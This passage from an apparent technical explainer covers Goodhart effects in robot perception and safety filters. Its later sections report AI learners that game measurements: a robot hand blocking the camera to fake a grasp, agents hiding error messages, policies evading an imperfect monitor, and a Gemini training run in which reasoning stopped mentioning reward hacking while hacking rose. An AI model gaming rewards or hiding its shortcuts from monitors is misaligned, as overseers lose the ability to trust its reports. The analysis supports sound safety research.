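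The 12% target applies to one attempt by the policy that produced the calibration data. If the filter rejects most harmless movements, a planner tends to try again, and the risk grows with each attempt, as it does with repeated readings of a shortcut. If the model's mistakes were independent, ten proposals for the same full bottle would raise the risk from 12% to 72%. An engineer who makes the threshold stricter therefore also has to limit retries.

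## Checking whether control feeds back into estimation error

In the fog tests, the experimenters put the robot in conditions that its estimator had never been trained on. A robot can also steer itself into such conditions. If a small estimation error moves it off its route to a place where the estimator is less accurate, the next error is larger and moves the robot further. Whether this happens depends on the controller as well as the estimator, so engineers can't rule it out by testing the estimator alone.

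In some systems it cannot happen, and these show which assumptions have to fail first.

### Errors that the controls cannot change

The Kalman filter is the standard estimator for linear systems with Gaussian noise. At each step it predicts the new state from the old estimate and the command, then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new sensor reading. Suppose a robot's position x changes at each step by the commanded distance u plus a random slip w with variance 0.01 m², and a sensor measures x with added noise v with variance 0.25 m².

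The true position becomes x + u + w, and the filter predicts x̂ + u. The command is in both, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. If the filter moves its prediction a fraction K of the way towards the reading, the new error is

e′ = (1 − K)(e − w) + Kv.

The error variance P therefore changes in the same way whatever the commands are:

P′ = 0.25(P + 0.01) / (P + 0.26).

The error variance settles at about 0.045 m², with K at 0.18, so the typical error is 0.21 m whatever the robot's speed or path. The estimate is right on average given all past readings and commands, so a planner that prefers large estimated margins does not systematically select overestimates. The error has no upper limit, however, so a safety filter still needs a buffer.

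*Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) gives the general version for a linear system with several state variables. The estimation error affects how the system moves, because the controller acts on the estimate, but the movement does not affect the error.

The cancellation requires the filter to have an accurate model of how each command moves the robot. If the robot moves 10% further than commanded, a tenth of each command stays in the error. The estimate then lags behind the true position by 9 cm when the robot moves 0.2 m per step, and by 18 cm when it moves 0.4 m per step. The filter still computes a typical error of 0.21 m, so the lag can't be detected from its variance.

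### The dual effect

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974), in *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, call a control's effect dual if it changes the uncertainty about the state as well as the state itself. The control has no dual effect in the Kalman filter's case.

A small change to the sensor is enough to make estimation error depend on control. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, keeps the linear dynamics and Gaussian noise but gives the sensor a noise variance of 1 + x², so it is less accurate away from zero. In Corva's example, the system can stay at zero or move to 2, and the variance of the state estimate before the next reading is 2 either way. After the reading, that variance is 0.67 if the system stayed and 1.43 if it moved. Many real sensors behave like this. For example,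 a camera measures distant objects less accurately than near ones.

A dual effect can also reduce uncertainty. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) studies a controller that has to learn an unknown number θ from readings of θu plus noise, where u is the controller's input. Each input reduces the variance of the estimate from P to P/(1 + Pu²), so with P = 1, an input of 2 reduces it to 0.2. If θ is how strongly a robot's brakes respond, the robot learns nothing about θ unless it brakes.

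Engineers often design the estimator and the controller separately and let the controller treat the estimate as the truth. According to Bar-Shalom and Tse's theorem for linear systems with quadratic costs, this is optimal if and only if the control has no second-order dual effect, meaning that it doesn't change the error variance. Derpich and Yüksel (2021), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, showed that the "only if" half is false. In their counterexample, the sensor gives only the sign of the state, and only at every second step. Pushing the state away from zero makes its sign easier to predict, so the reading becomes less informative. But a controller that treats the estimate as the truth doesn't push at that moment, and is still optimal. So even if engineers can prove that such a controller is optimal, they still have to check whether its commands affect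 the error.

### How an error can grow

A dual effect becomes dangerous when estimation errors push the system towards states where those errors are larger. In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) calculate when this process stays under control. Their system is linear with known dynamics, such as a simplified car, and its software estimates its position from camera images.

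Their argument combines two inequalities. Let E be the largest estimation error during a run and d the system's largest distance from the states in its training data. The error is at most R₀ at the training states and grows by at most S for each metre away from them, so

E ≤ R₀ + S·d.

This holds only within a radius r of the training data, where the engineers have measured S. The second inequality concerns the controller. Without estimation errors, the system would stay within a distance D of the training data, because that is how far the plan departs from it. Errors add to this. If g is the largest displacement that errors of up to one metre can cause, then

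d ≤ D + g·E.

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives E ≤ R₀ + S(D + gE). If Sg is less than 1, we can solve for E:

E ≤ (S·D + R₀) / (1 − S·g).

The bound printed in the paper has D where it should have S·D, although the proof starts from the correct inequality. The printed bound is valid but looser than necessary when S is below 1, and it can be too small when S is above 1.

Suppose a delivery robot was trained on images taken from the middle of a corridor and plans to swerve by up to D = 0.5 m. Let S = 0.2, R₀ = 0.1 m and r = 2 m. These numbers are illustrative.

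| Gain g | Bound on the error | Bound on the distance from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 m | 0.50 m |
| 1 | 0.25 m | 0.75 m |
| 2 | 0.33 m | 1.17 m |
| 3 | 0.50 m | 2.00 m |

With g = 3, the planned swerve alone can lead to an error of up to 0.20 m. That error can displace the robot by another 0.6 m, which raises the possible error to 0.32 m, then to 0.39 m, and so on towards 0.5 m. By then the robot may be 2 m from its training data, which is as far as the guarantee extends. With g = 4, the formula gives a maximum distance of 4.5 m, but nobody has measured S that far out. The guarantee therefore fails well before g = 5, where Sg reaches 1.

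The planner affects this calculation through both D and g. If it saves time by planning swerves of 1 m, the largest permitted gain falls from 3 to 2. Making the controller correct its course more sharply may raise g. Dean and colleagues note a trade-off between how closely a controller can follow its route and how insensitive it can be to errors. Scoring more routes does not weaken the bound as long as every route stays within D.

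To estimate S, Dean and colleagues sample densely around each training state and take the steepest change in error they find, plus an allowance for the gaps between samples. With a radius of 2 m and a spacing of 0.1 m, their grid needs 400 points around each training state for two state variables and 160,000 for four.

Engineers can calculate the gain g from the model of the dynamics. They can also add a constant 10 cm to the estimate on a test track and measure how far the robot drifts. The drift gives only a lower limit on g, because a poorly damped robot may respond more strongly to an error that swings back and forth than to a constant one.

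### Controllers that left their training data

Proofs of this kind often set stricter conditions than necessary, so Dean and colleagues asked whether a looser one would be enough. They show that in general it would not be for systems in which a constant error causes the largest displacement. For any controller of such a system that should settle at a training state where the error is zero, they construct an error function with slope S = 1/g that prevents the system from settling. With a slope of 0.2, for example, the system can fail to settle at a gain of 5. A real camera's errors may be more favourable, but engineers would need to know more than their slope to tell.

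Dean and colleagues also compared controllers in simulation. In one task, a controller steered a white circle using 64 × 64 pixel images of it. In another, a car followed a course using images from its dashboard camera. They tried two ways of locating the car: a neural network trained on about 30,000 images, and software that matched each image to a database of about 200 images taken at known positions.

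One standard controller used a Kalman filter, and another was designed for bounded errors of any pattern. Both drove the system away from the training data until perception and control failed, whereas controllers that satisfied the limit on g stayed close to the data. The Kalman filter did the same calculations as in the corridor, but they assumed uniform sensor noise, and here the noise varied from place to place. The second controller's error bound failed for the same reason. The paper reports median tracking errors over 200 runs, so we can't tell from it how often a standard controller would fail elsewhere.

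A low average error does not prevent such failures. Dean and Recht construct an unstable system whose position estimates are exact throughout a bounded region, except at a single point where the estimate is zero. They choose a series of targets that takes the system through that point, where the wrong estimate sends it out of the region and its position grows without limit. Random tests would almost never find the faulty point, but a planner that tries many routes has many more chances to pass through a small faulty area.

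If engineers can bound the error by the same ε everywhere within the radius, the bound doesn't grow as the robot moves outwards, and the loop disappears. The robot then stays inside as long as D + gε ≤ r. Dean and Recht obtain such a bound by steering the system to evenly spread positions during training. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, halving their bound on the performance lost to imperfect perception takes 64 times as many samples when the images depend on two position variables, and 256 times as many when they depend on four.

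### A calibration that changes the route

Many robots use large pretrained networks whose errors don't follow a known slope. Engineers might instead drive the robot around, record its errors and add a buffer that covers most of them. But a robot with a larger buffer takes different routes, so it sees obstacles from different positions, and the recorded errors may no longer be representative. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem closed-loop distribution shift. It can invalidate a statistical guarantee even if the rooms, lighting and network stay the same.

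They solve this by calibrating over positions instead of routes. They used a network that draws boxes around chairs in a room. For each of 400 simulated rooms, they computed the boxes from 2,000 sampled positions and found the smallest enlargement that would make the boxes cover every chair visible from each position. This enlargement is the room's score, so the worst position determines it. The planner uses only these 2,000 positions, so the score covers the views along any route it chooses.

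Dixit and colleagues then use conformal prediction to turn the 400 scores into a guarantee for a new room. If the new room comes from the same distribution as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least an 85% chance of being no higher than the 341st smallest of the 400 scores. They set the threshold slightly above that score so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn.

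The drawback of their method is a much larger buffer. In a test with a four-legged robot, it added 0.73 m to each side of every box. A conventional calibration, which averages over positions as well as rooms, added 0.02 m. With the larger buffer, a 1.8 m gap between chairs leaves about 0.4 m of free space.

The robot can recover much of this space as it moves. The guarantee covers all positions in a room at once, so when it holds in a room, the inflated boxes contain every visible chair from every viewpoint. The software can therefore keep only the area where the boxes from successive views overlap. This is risky with the smaller buffer, because one view that misses a chair removes it from the map for the rest of the run.

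In 30 real layouts with four to eight chairs, the robot with the larger buffer was safe in 90% of trials and took paths of similar length. The robot with the smaller buffer wrongly classified part of a chair as free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. The 90% result is consistent with the guaranteed 85%, although with 30 trials the true rate could be from about 73% to 98%.

A better network needs a smaller buffer, but the rooms used to train it can't also be used to calibrate it. In simulation, Dixit and colleagues split 400 rooms between training and calibration. With 200 for each, the buffer was 0.64 m and the robot reached its goal 94% of the time. With 300 for training and 100 for calibration, the buffer grew to 0.93 m and the success rate fell to 76%.

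The guarantee applies only to chairs that don't move. The remaining 15% is a share of rooms, so the planner can't increase it by searching harder within a room. A manager could increase it by choosing rooms with routes that look clear, because missed chairs make a room look clear.

### More misdetections but fewer collisions

Dixit and colleagues also tested what happens when the planner changes but the calibration does not. Their planner weighs the cost of reaching an intermediate point against the remaining distance to the goal. They increased the weight on the remaining distance tenfold and used KL divergence to measure how far the robot's positions departed from the calibration sample.

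| Calibration | Weight on remaining distance | KL divergence | Runs with a misdetection | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over positions | 1 | 2.09 | 54% | 14% |
| Average over positions | 10 | 2.72 | 64% | 2% |
| Worst position | 1 | 1.48 | 0% | 0% |
| Worst position | 10 | 2.04 | 2% | 0% |

The paper's own figures show that with the conventional calibration, misdetections rose but collisions fell. Its main text contradicts them by saying that the larger shift led to more collisions, and the paper does not explain the fall. The new routes may have passed fewer of the chairs that the software missed.

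The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for a harmful feedback loop than the text suggests. If each setting was tested in 100 rooms, as in the paper's main simulations, chance could plausibly explain the rise from 54% to 64%, but could much less easily explain the fall from 14% to 2%. The result also shows why engineers should record errors and collisions separately. A team that counted only collisions would have concluded that the new planner was safer, although its map was wrong at least as often.

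### Protection that depends on who is driving

A policy can also seem robust to errors when tested on recorded data but lose that robustness once it controls the robot. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (Malili, 2026) found this in simulated robot arms that learned to pick up objects by copying human demonstrations. Malili added random noise to the object's measured position during training, a common way to make policies less sensitive to sensor errors.

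The policies learned to rely partly on the position of their own arm. In the demonstrations, a person who could see the object steered the arm towards it, so the arm's position was a clue to where the object was. A trained policy gives the sensor reading a weight of

α = V / (V + s²),

where s² is the variance of the training noise and V is the variance of the error in the clue from the arm. For one type of policy that picked up a can, the clue's typical error was about 7 mm. With 12 mm of training noise, α was 0.25. On recorded data, a reading that was wrong by 10 mm therefore moved the policy's implied estimate of the can's position by only 2.5 mm.

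When the policy controls the arm, the arm's position depends on the policy's own estimate, so it is no longer independent evidence. In a simplified version, the policy moves the arm to its estimate at each step and then uses the new arm position as evidence for the next estimate. If the reading is always 10 mm too far left, the arm is off by 2.5 mm after one step, 4.4 mm after two and 9.4 mm after ten. The error approaches 10 mm, the same as if the policy had relied on the reading alone.

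Malili tested this by adding a constant 10 mm error to the readings. Fifteen policies performed well enough, and had an α far enough below 1, for the test to be informative. All fifteen followed the error more than they had on recorded data. Malili had predicted that all of them would follow it almost completely, but only eight did. For the simpler of the two types of policy, a further check suggested that those that followed the error only partly were not protected from it, because they were just as slow to respond when the object really moved.

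By the sampling test, this failure is causal because the arm's position predicts the object's position among recorded states, but not when the policy sets the arm's position. Steele's wedding rings stop predicting births in the same way. In Dean and colleagues' loop, by contrast, the error is extremal because a robot that technicians pushed to the same off-route position would make the same error. The controller only moves the robot to that position.

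Training with noise also made policies less successful when they were given perfect readings, though the effect was weak for the simpler type of policy. Policies of the more complex type always picked up the can if they had been trained without noise. Their success rate fell to 88% after training with 6 mm of noise, 65% with 12 mm and 22% with 24 mm. All the results come from simulations with artificial noise, and real camera errors are less regular.

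### Networks that shift their own data

In *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, Lippi (2026) studies the same problem in networks that help control a machine. Engineers often have to collect training data while a conventional controller keeps the machine stable. Adding the trained network changes how the machine moves, and therefore which states the network has to handle.

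Lippi simulated an oscillator with one moving part and a spring that stiffens as it stretches. The network learned from 150 samples of movements with an amplitude of about 0.3, where the stiffening is barely noticeable. It then had to help the oscillator make much larger movements. When the network's weights were fixed, the system diverged in 64 of 100 runs.

That figure overstates how much of the shift the network caused, because Lippi also set the machine a more demanding task. A fairer test would keep the task the same and compare the states the machine visits with and without the network.

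Lippi's remedy is to let the network keep learning while it operates. In the 36 runs that stayed stable, this reduced the mean squared tracking error from 0.12 to 0.004. But the error was 0.71, worse than with fixed weights, when the network learned too slowly, and 19 when it learned fast without a limit on the size of each update. Because the network keeps changing, an error bound measured on one version may also not hold for the next.

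## Finding actions that change the measurement and not the hazard

A controller can make a robot's estimates worse by moving the robot to places where the camera software is inaccurate. But for the robot that hit a trolley while braking in pulses, the braking itself changed the reading. Causal Goodhart, in the strict sense, occurs when an action changes the estimate for a given true state.

### The path from the hazard to the filter

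Information about a trolley reaches the safety filter through a chain of causes:

trolley's distance → light reaching the camera → image → estimated distance → filter

The estimate is useful because moving the trolley changes everything after it in the chain, including the estimate. But an action can also change the estimate by affecting a later step in the chain, without moving the trolley. Manheim and Garrabrant divide causal Goodhart into three forms by where the regulator intervenes, and all three can occur on the delivery robot.

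In metric manipulation, the regulator sets the metric's value without changing anything else. A robot comes close to this when it turns its camera towards an empty side aisle. Its software then computes the distance to the end of that aisle, which is the same whether a trolley is one metre ahead of the robot or ten.

An intermediary intervention sets a variable that lies between the goal and the metric. At night, the camera detects the trolley by the robot's headlamp. If the robot switches the lamp off to save power, the image is black whether or not a trolley is there, even though the camera still points the right way. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the goal and the metric become independent once the regulator fixes the variable between them.

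A shared cause, such as speed, affects both the goal and the metric. A faster robot needs more room to stop and also takes blurrier images. Suppose a trolley is 4 m away and the robot speeds up from 1.6 to 2 m/s. Its stopping distance grows from 3.2 to 5 m, so the true margin falls from +0.8 m to −1 m. If the blur hides the trolley and the software instead uses the distance to a wall 8 m away, the estimated margin rises from 0.8 to 3 m. Because speeding up also changes the true state, engineers have to separate the effect of the blur from that of the longer stopping distance.

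Acting on a shared cause can also do some good. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains general test-taking skills. Scores on two tests then probably correlate less than before, though the students may be no worse off. Similarly, a fleet manager who limits every robot to 0.8 m/s makes the robots safer and their images sharper. But if speed caused part of the correlation engineers measured at mixed speeds, the estimate will be less useful for telling which of the slow robots are in danger.

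### Listing the paths

Before an accident happens, engineers can list the robot's actions and check whether each one can change the estimate without changing the hazard. If an action can, they check whether the objective rewards the result. The table applies these checks to a robot that earns points for speed and loses points whenever its estimated margin is below zero.

| Action | Path to the estimate that avoids the hazard | Does the objective reward it? |
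|---|---|---|
| Turn the camera aside | the image shows a different place | yes, the penalty disappears |
| Switch off the headlamp | the trolley reflects no light | yes, if the software treats a black image as open floor |
| Speed up | blur hides the trolley | yes, through both the speed points and the missing penalty |
| Brake in pulses | the camera tips, so the trolley appears farther away | yes, the robot keeps moving without a penalty |
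| Restart the camera software | the software repeats its last estimate until it is running again | yes, if the last estimate was a safe one |
| Sound the horn | none, because the estimate changes only if someone moves the trolley | yes, but for a real improvement |

To check each action on the list, engineers can mount a laser on the robot and compare readings taken at the same true distance with and without the action. If only the camera's estimate changes, the action affects the measurement and not the true distance. The action must not disturb the laser's mount, or both readings may change together.

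Whether the robot learns to avoid penalties by turning the camera depends on how it chooses its actions. A planner that predicts where the robot and the trolley will be, but not what the camera will show, predicts no benefit from turning the camera. A policy trained on rewards computed from x̂ can learn to turn the camera without predicting what it will show, because training reinforces any turn that happens to avoid a penalty.

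### When looking away pays more than braking

As an illustration, suppose the robot is moving at 1.6 m/s, a trolley is 3.4 m ahead, and the true margin is +0.2 m. Over the next half second, the robot can brake, which keeps the margin the same, or hold its speed, which reduces the margin by 0.8 m. Holding speed earns 2 points, and an estimated margin below zero loses 10. If the robot turns its camera aside, the software detects a wall 6 m away.

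| Action | True margin | Estimated margin | Reward | Estimated margin if unseen floor counts as unsafe | Reward under that rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake, camera ahead | +0.2 m | +0.2 m | 0 | +0.2 m | 0 |
| Hold speed, camera ahead | −0.6 m | −0.6 m | −8 | −0.6 m | −8 |
| Hold speed, camera aside | −0.6 m | +2.8 m | +2 | −3.2 m | −8 |

Looking away scores highest under the original objective. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* tentatively compares this to a person who avoids doctors because people who hear no bad news about their health are usually healthy.

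The last two columns show the results when the software assumes that all unseen floor holds an obstacle. With the camera turned aside, the nearest unseen floor is right in front of the robot, so the computed distance is zero and braking becomes the best choice. The software could instead scale the penalty by the probability q that the unseen floor holds an obstacle. Looking away then earns 2 − 10q, which is less than braking earns when q exceeds 0.2.

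The rule makes the robot slower. At a blind corner with only 1 m of visible floor, it can go no faster than about 0.9 m/s. The software also has to determine which parts of the floor are actually visible. If it counts floor as seen whenever the camera points at it, the robot can still benefit from switching off the headlamp. The rule has to be part of the objective as well as the filter, or training will continue to reward looking away whenever the filter fails to prevent it.

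### Looking away and looking around

A robot that stops at a junction and turns its camera to check for forklifts also changes the measurement without changing the hazard. Engineers want to keep this behaviour, so they need a way to distinguish it from turning the camera away from a hazard.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) formally defines observation interference by an AI assistant that shares a person's goals but not all of the person's information. An action interferes with observation if another action has the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but gives the person a strictly more informative observation. One observation is at least as informative as another if someone could produce the second from the first, perhaps by adding noise, without knowing the state.

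We can apply this definition to the robot by putting the safety filter in the person's place. Pointing the camera at a blank ceiling is interference, because anyone could produce that image without looking down the corridor. But the definition doesn't flag a robot that drives forward while filming a side aisle, because neither the aisle view nor the corridor view can be produced from the other.

A more practical test is whether the action is still worth taking when unseen floor counts as unsafe. Stopping to look into the side aisle passes, because it takes only a few seconds and may let the robot cross the junction faster. Driving forward while looking aside fails, because the robot is moving onto floor it isn't looking at.

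Emmons and colleagues prove that when the assistant has no private information, there is always an optimal solution in which it doesn't interfere with what the person observes. In one example, an assistant installs software that a person needs for an experiment, and the installation works half the time. Running the experiment is worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so the person should skip it and get zero. If the assistant turns logging on, the person runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average, so the best assistant turns logging on even though the log reveals its errors.

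Interfering with what a person observes can sometimes help them. In another example, the assistant knows which versions of a program will work on the person's computer and hides the others from the list. The list then contains less information, but a person who knows why the assistant hides versions can tell that the remaining ones work. A delivery robot might likewise delete known reflections from the map it shows an operator. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant never needs to interfere in this way if it can tell the person what it knows, though they caution that communication takes effort and can fail.

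These results assume that the assistant and the person share a goal. A learning system rewarded based on what a person or sensor observes may have no incentive to keep those observations accurate.

### Learners that changed the reading

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. People had compared pairs of short video clips and chosen the one closer to the goal. Software fitted a reward function to their choices, and the robot was trained to maximize it.

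The hand affected the evaluators' judgement by changing the image, without affecting the object. Whether the gap is strictly causal depends on what counts as the state. If a technician had put the hand in the same place, the evaluators would presumably have made the same mistake, so someone who includes the hand's position in the state could call the gap extremal. The list of paths would include the hand in either case. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth. The hand could still block the view, but this was harder to mistake for a grasp.

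Ashton (2021), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning*, built an explicit test of metric manipulation in which a simulated dog in Scotland decides whether to wear a coat for its walk. The dog earns 8 points for going out in the sun without a coat and 4 for going out in the rain with one, and it loses 8 for a wrong choice. High air pressure brings sun 90% of the time, and low pressure brings rain 90% of the time. A barometer reads the pressure correctly 90% of the time. The dog can also wait a turn or press a button that sets the barometer to high, and it loses 1 point each time it does either.

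After a genuine high reading, the chance of sun is 82%, so going out without a coat is worth 0.82 × 8 − 0.18 × 8 = 5.1 points. After the dog presses the button, the reading is also high, but the chance of sun is only 50%, so the same choice is worth 0 points. The best strategy is to wait for a genuine high reading.

Ashton trained two standard algorithms ten times each with the pressure hidden. A2C is on-policy, meaning that it learns only from experience produced by its current policy. It found the best strategy every time and averaged 4.15 points. DQN is off-policy, so it can also learn from experience produced by other policies. In all ten runs, it learned to press the button whenever the barometer was low and then go out without a coat, which earned an average of 2.05 points. Putting on a coat after a low reading would have earned about 3.5. When the pressure was visible, neither algorithm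 pressed the button.

DQN learns from random samples of its stored experience. Ashton suggests that DQN mixed the high rewards that followed genuine readings with the poor ones that followed a press, because the stored readings didn't include the previous action. This explanation is tentative, and Ashton notes that A2C's success may be specific to this small problem. Giving the learner its previous observations and actions might also prevent this mixing. For a robot, this would mean storing the camera's direction, the lamp setting and the last few commands with every distance estimate.

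### Feedback from people who see only part

The grasping robot learned from human feedback, as many language models now do. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse what such training rewards when the people giving feedback see only part of what happened. They assume that a person forms a belief about what happened from what they observe, then judges the result they expect given that belief. Under this assumption, standard training maximizes how good the behaviour looks to that person.

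Let J be a policy's true average value and J_obs its average value as it appears to the person. Lang and colleagues split the difference into an average overestimation E⁺ and an average underestimation E⁻, so that

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻.

Suppose that the policy that looks best is not truly the best, and that the truly best policy does not look best. Compared with the truly best policy, the one that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. It must therefore have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first outcome deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, which means lowering J to make a good impression. A delivery robot engages in deceptive inflation if it turns its camera aside and so makes its estimated margin too large. Stopping every metre to scan an empty corridor would be overjustification.

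Their theorem assumes that the state alone determines the observation, so an action can change the observation only by changing the state. To apply the theorem to the robot, we have to include the camera's direction in the state.

In the paper's main example, an AI system installs software and can hide error messages. A person who sees no message about an installation assigns some probability to the system having hidden a failure. When this probability is low, training favours hiding errors. When it is high enough, training stops favouring it, and in experiments with a simulated evaluator the switch came exactly where the theory predicted. Counting unseen floor as unsafe works for the same reason. Too much suspicion also causes problems. In a second example, an evaluator who suspects a failure whenever there is no message teaches the system to print a long log that the evaluator doesn't want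 to read.

A training method can take into account what the person could not see. This produced the best policy in three of four tests, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck. The method can't always work. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the system would have hidden an error, so feedback alone cannot show how much the person minds errors being hidden. For some cases, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests a simpler precaution, fitting the reward model only to what the person saw. If people label a drive as safe from camera footage and the reward model also receives the laser log, it may learn to reward drives that the log shows to be dangerous.

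A monitor that detects concealment also changes the incentives, but training can change how well the monitor works. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses agents that earn rewards for completing a mission and receive penalties when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. Training can favour the violation whenever it earns more than complying does, after subtracting expected penalties. Suppose engineers replace the rule about unseen floor with a 10-point penalty whenever a sensor detects the robot looking away. If the sensor detects half of these turns, looking away earns 2 − 5 = −3 points on average, and braking is better. If the policy then learns quick turns that the sensor detects only 10% of the time, looking away earns 2 − 1 = +1 point on average and is again better than braking.

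Engineers therefore have to test the monitor against the policy as it trains. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier research because it mostly tested fixed models, which showed little about how deception adapts to repeated feedback. The paper models the agent and the monitor as players in a game where the evaluator sees only part of what happened.

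### Training on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for reward hacking. A model is reward hacking when it earns its reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task. If training penalizes reasoning that mentions shortcuts, the model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

In one training run at Google, the training signal acted directly on the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that counted these words would have shown a large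 improvement while the behaviour got worse.

If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start. The unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46, and the openly discussed ones fell only from about 89 to 80. The 61% drop is therefore mostly a change in wording and greatly overstates how much open hacking declined.

For comparison, in a similar run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the drop. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. In the terms used for the robot, the training rewarded metric manipulation, which the model could do without intending to deceive.

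### How easily engineers can avoid these errors

Garrabrant wrote in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that no good AI example of causal Goodhart came to mind. Garrabrant added that most AI did not act in environments where it would be a problem, and that where it did, the errors were "easily avoided". As a precaution, *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggested using statistical methods to infer which variables cause which, and checking that the proxy causes the goal before intervening on it.

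Manheim disagreed in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, arguing that caution helps less against causal errors than against regressional and extremal ones. Inferring causes reliably can require testing every combination of actions. A robot with ten on-off commands has 1,024 combinations, and one with twenty has more than a million. Limiting a system's impact doesn't solve the problem either, because the system predicts its impact with the same mistaken causal model. Manheim expected these errors to appear in full deployment and not in limited tests, where people choose the available actions and understand their effects.

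The evidence since then supports part of each view. The grasping hand, which appeared in the same year as Garrabrant's remark, and Ashton's barometer both show that causal errors can occur in small simulations, contrary to Manheim's expectation. But the known cases were fairly simple to fix. OpenAI added lines to a scene, and in Google's comparison run, removing the reasoning from view was enough to prevent the drop in mentions of hacking. Developers may also be getting better at preventing such behaviour in general. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is reassuring to the extent that the tests also catch cheating that a model doesn't mention.

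Garrabrant's remark is therefore more accurate about fixing a path than about finding one. A delivery robot has a few dozen commands, so its engineers can list most of the paths and remove some, for example by bolting the camera in place. An AI agent that can edit files, run programs and write its own reports has far more ways to change what its evaluators see. Its developers can't list them all, so they need some measurements that the agent can't tamper with.

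## Allowing for errors chosen by another agent

Bolting the camera in place stops a robot from changing its own measurements, but people can still change them. Once the warehouse worker who taped his trolley had found a way to make the camera software err, he could use it whenever he wanted the robots to drive on, rather than waiting for a mistake to happen by chance.

### Why the frequency of errors stops mattering

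Suppose again that the software's random errors have a spread of 0.5 m and that the filter keeps a buffer of two spreads, or 1.0 m. Noise exceeds this buffer on 2.3% of shortcuts. Now suppose the worker can make the software overstate the distance by 1.2 m. Noise alone would produce an error that large less than 1% of the time, but the buffer fails every time he uses his tape. (The robot's numbers are again illustrative.)

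As with accidental errors, a buffer as large as the largest error the worker can cause is enough, no matter how often he tries to cause one. Engineers therefore have to find out what limits his influence, which they can't learn from a record of how often large errors occur.

An agent can also do harm by adding an error smaller than the buffer. If the tape adds 0.6 m to the error from noise, the 1.0 m buffer fails whenever the noise adds more than 0.4 m, which happens 21% of the time. The engineers need a 1.6 m buffer to bring the failure rate back to 2.3%.

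Chosen errors can also last longer than random ones. Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, flew a drone that had to stay inside a square 6 m wide. With an ordinary safety filter, the drone stayed inside when they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.75 m to one of its position measurements. It flew out when they shifted the measurement by a constant 1.5 m. Such noise also exceeds 1.5 m in a given direction 2.3% of the time, but only briefly. These flights were demonstrations, so they don't show how often either kind of error would cause a failure.

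### Agents who respond to the metric

Even without tape, the worker could bring about any of Manheim and Garrabrant's other three effects: regressional, extremal or causal.

The worker could worsen a regressional effect by trying out parking places. Suppose there are twenty places where his trolley leaves equally little room, and the software makes a different but constant error at each. The largest overestimate of the room among the twenty averages 0.93 m, and there is a 37% chance that at least one exceeds the 1.0 m buffer. Limiting the planner to a few attempts doesn't help, because the worker does the searching. A Bayesian correction doesn't solve the problem either, because it assumes that the planner chose a route by its estimate. The worker can see how much room there really is, so he selects for the error itself.

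He could produce an extremal effect by parking in a dim corner where nobody has calibrated the software, or a causal effect by switching off the aisle lights as a robot approaches.

The worker's motive also depends on how the robots use the estimate. He has no reason to fool the camera until robots start blocking his aisle because of what it measures. Manheim and Garrabrant quote Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

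### Policies that leave no slack

An agent with little influence can still do a lot of harm if a policy has no margin for error, and optimization tends to remove the margin. Safe reinforcement learning trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping expected safety violations within a limit. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) call a problem tempting if some policy that breaks the limit earns more reward than the best policy that respects it. They prove that in a tempting problem, the best permitted policy exactly reaches the limit.

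To see why, suppose the limit on expected cost is 5. A cautious policy has an expected cost of 3, and a faster, unsafe policy earns more but has an expected cost of 13. A robot that uses the fast policy on one run in five and the cautious one on the rest has an expected cost of exactly 5 and earns more than it would with the cautious policy alone. The cautious policy is therefore not the best permitted one, and the same argument rules out any other policy whose expected cost is below the limit. The proof concerns averages over many runs and assumes that the robot can choose randomly between policies at the start of each run.

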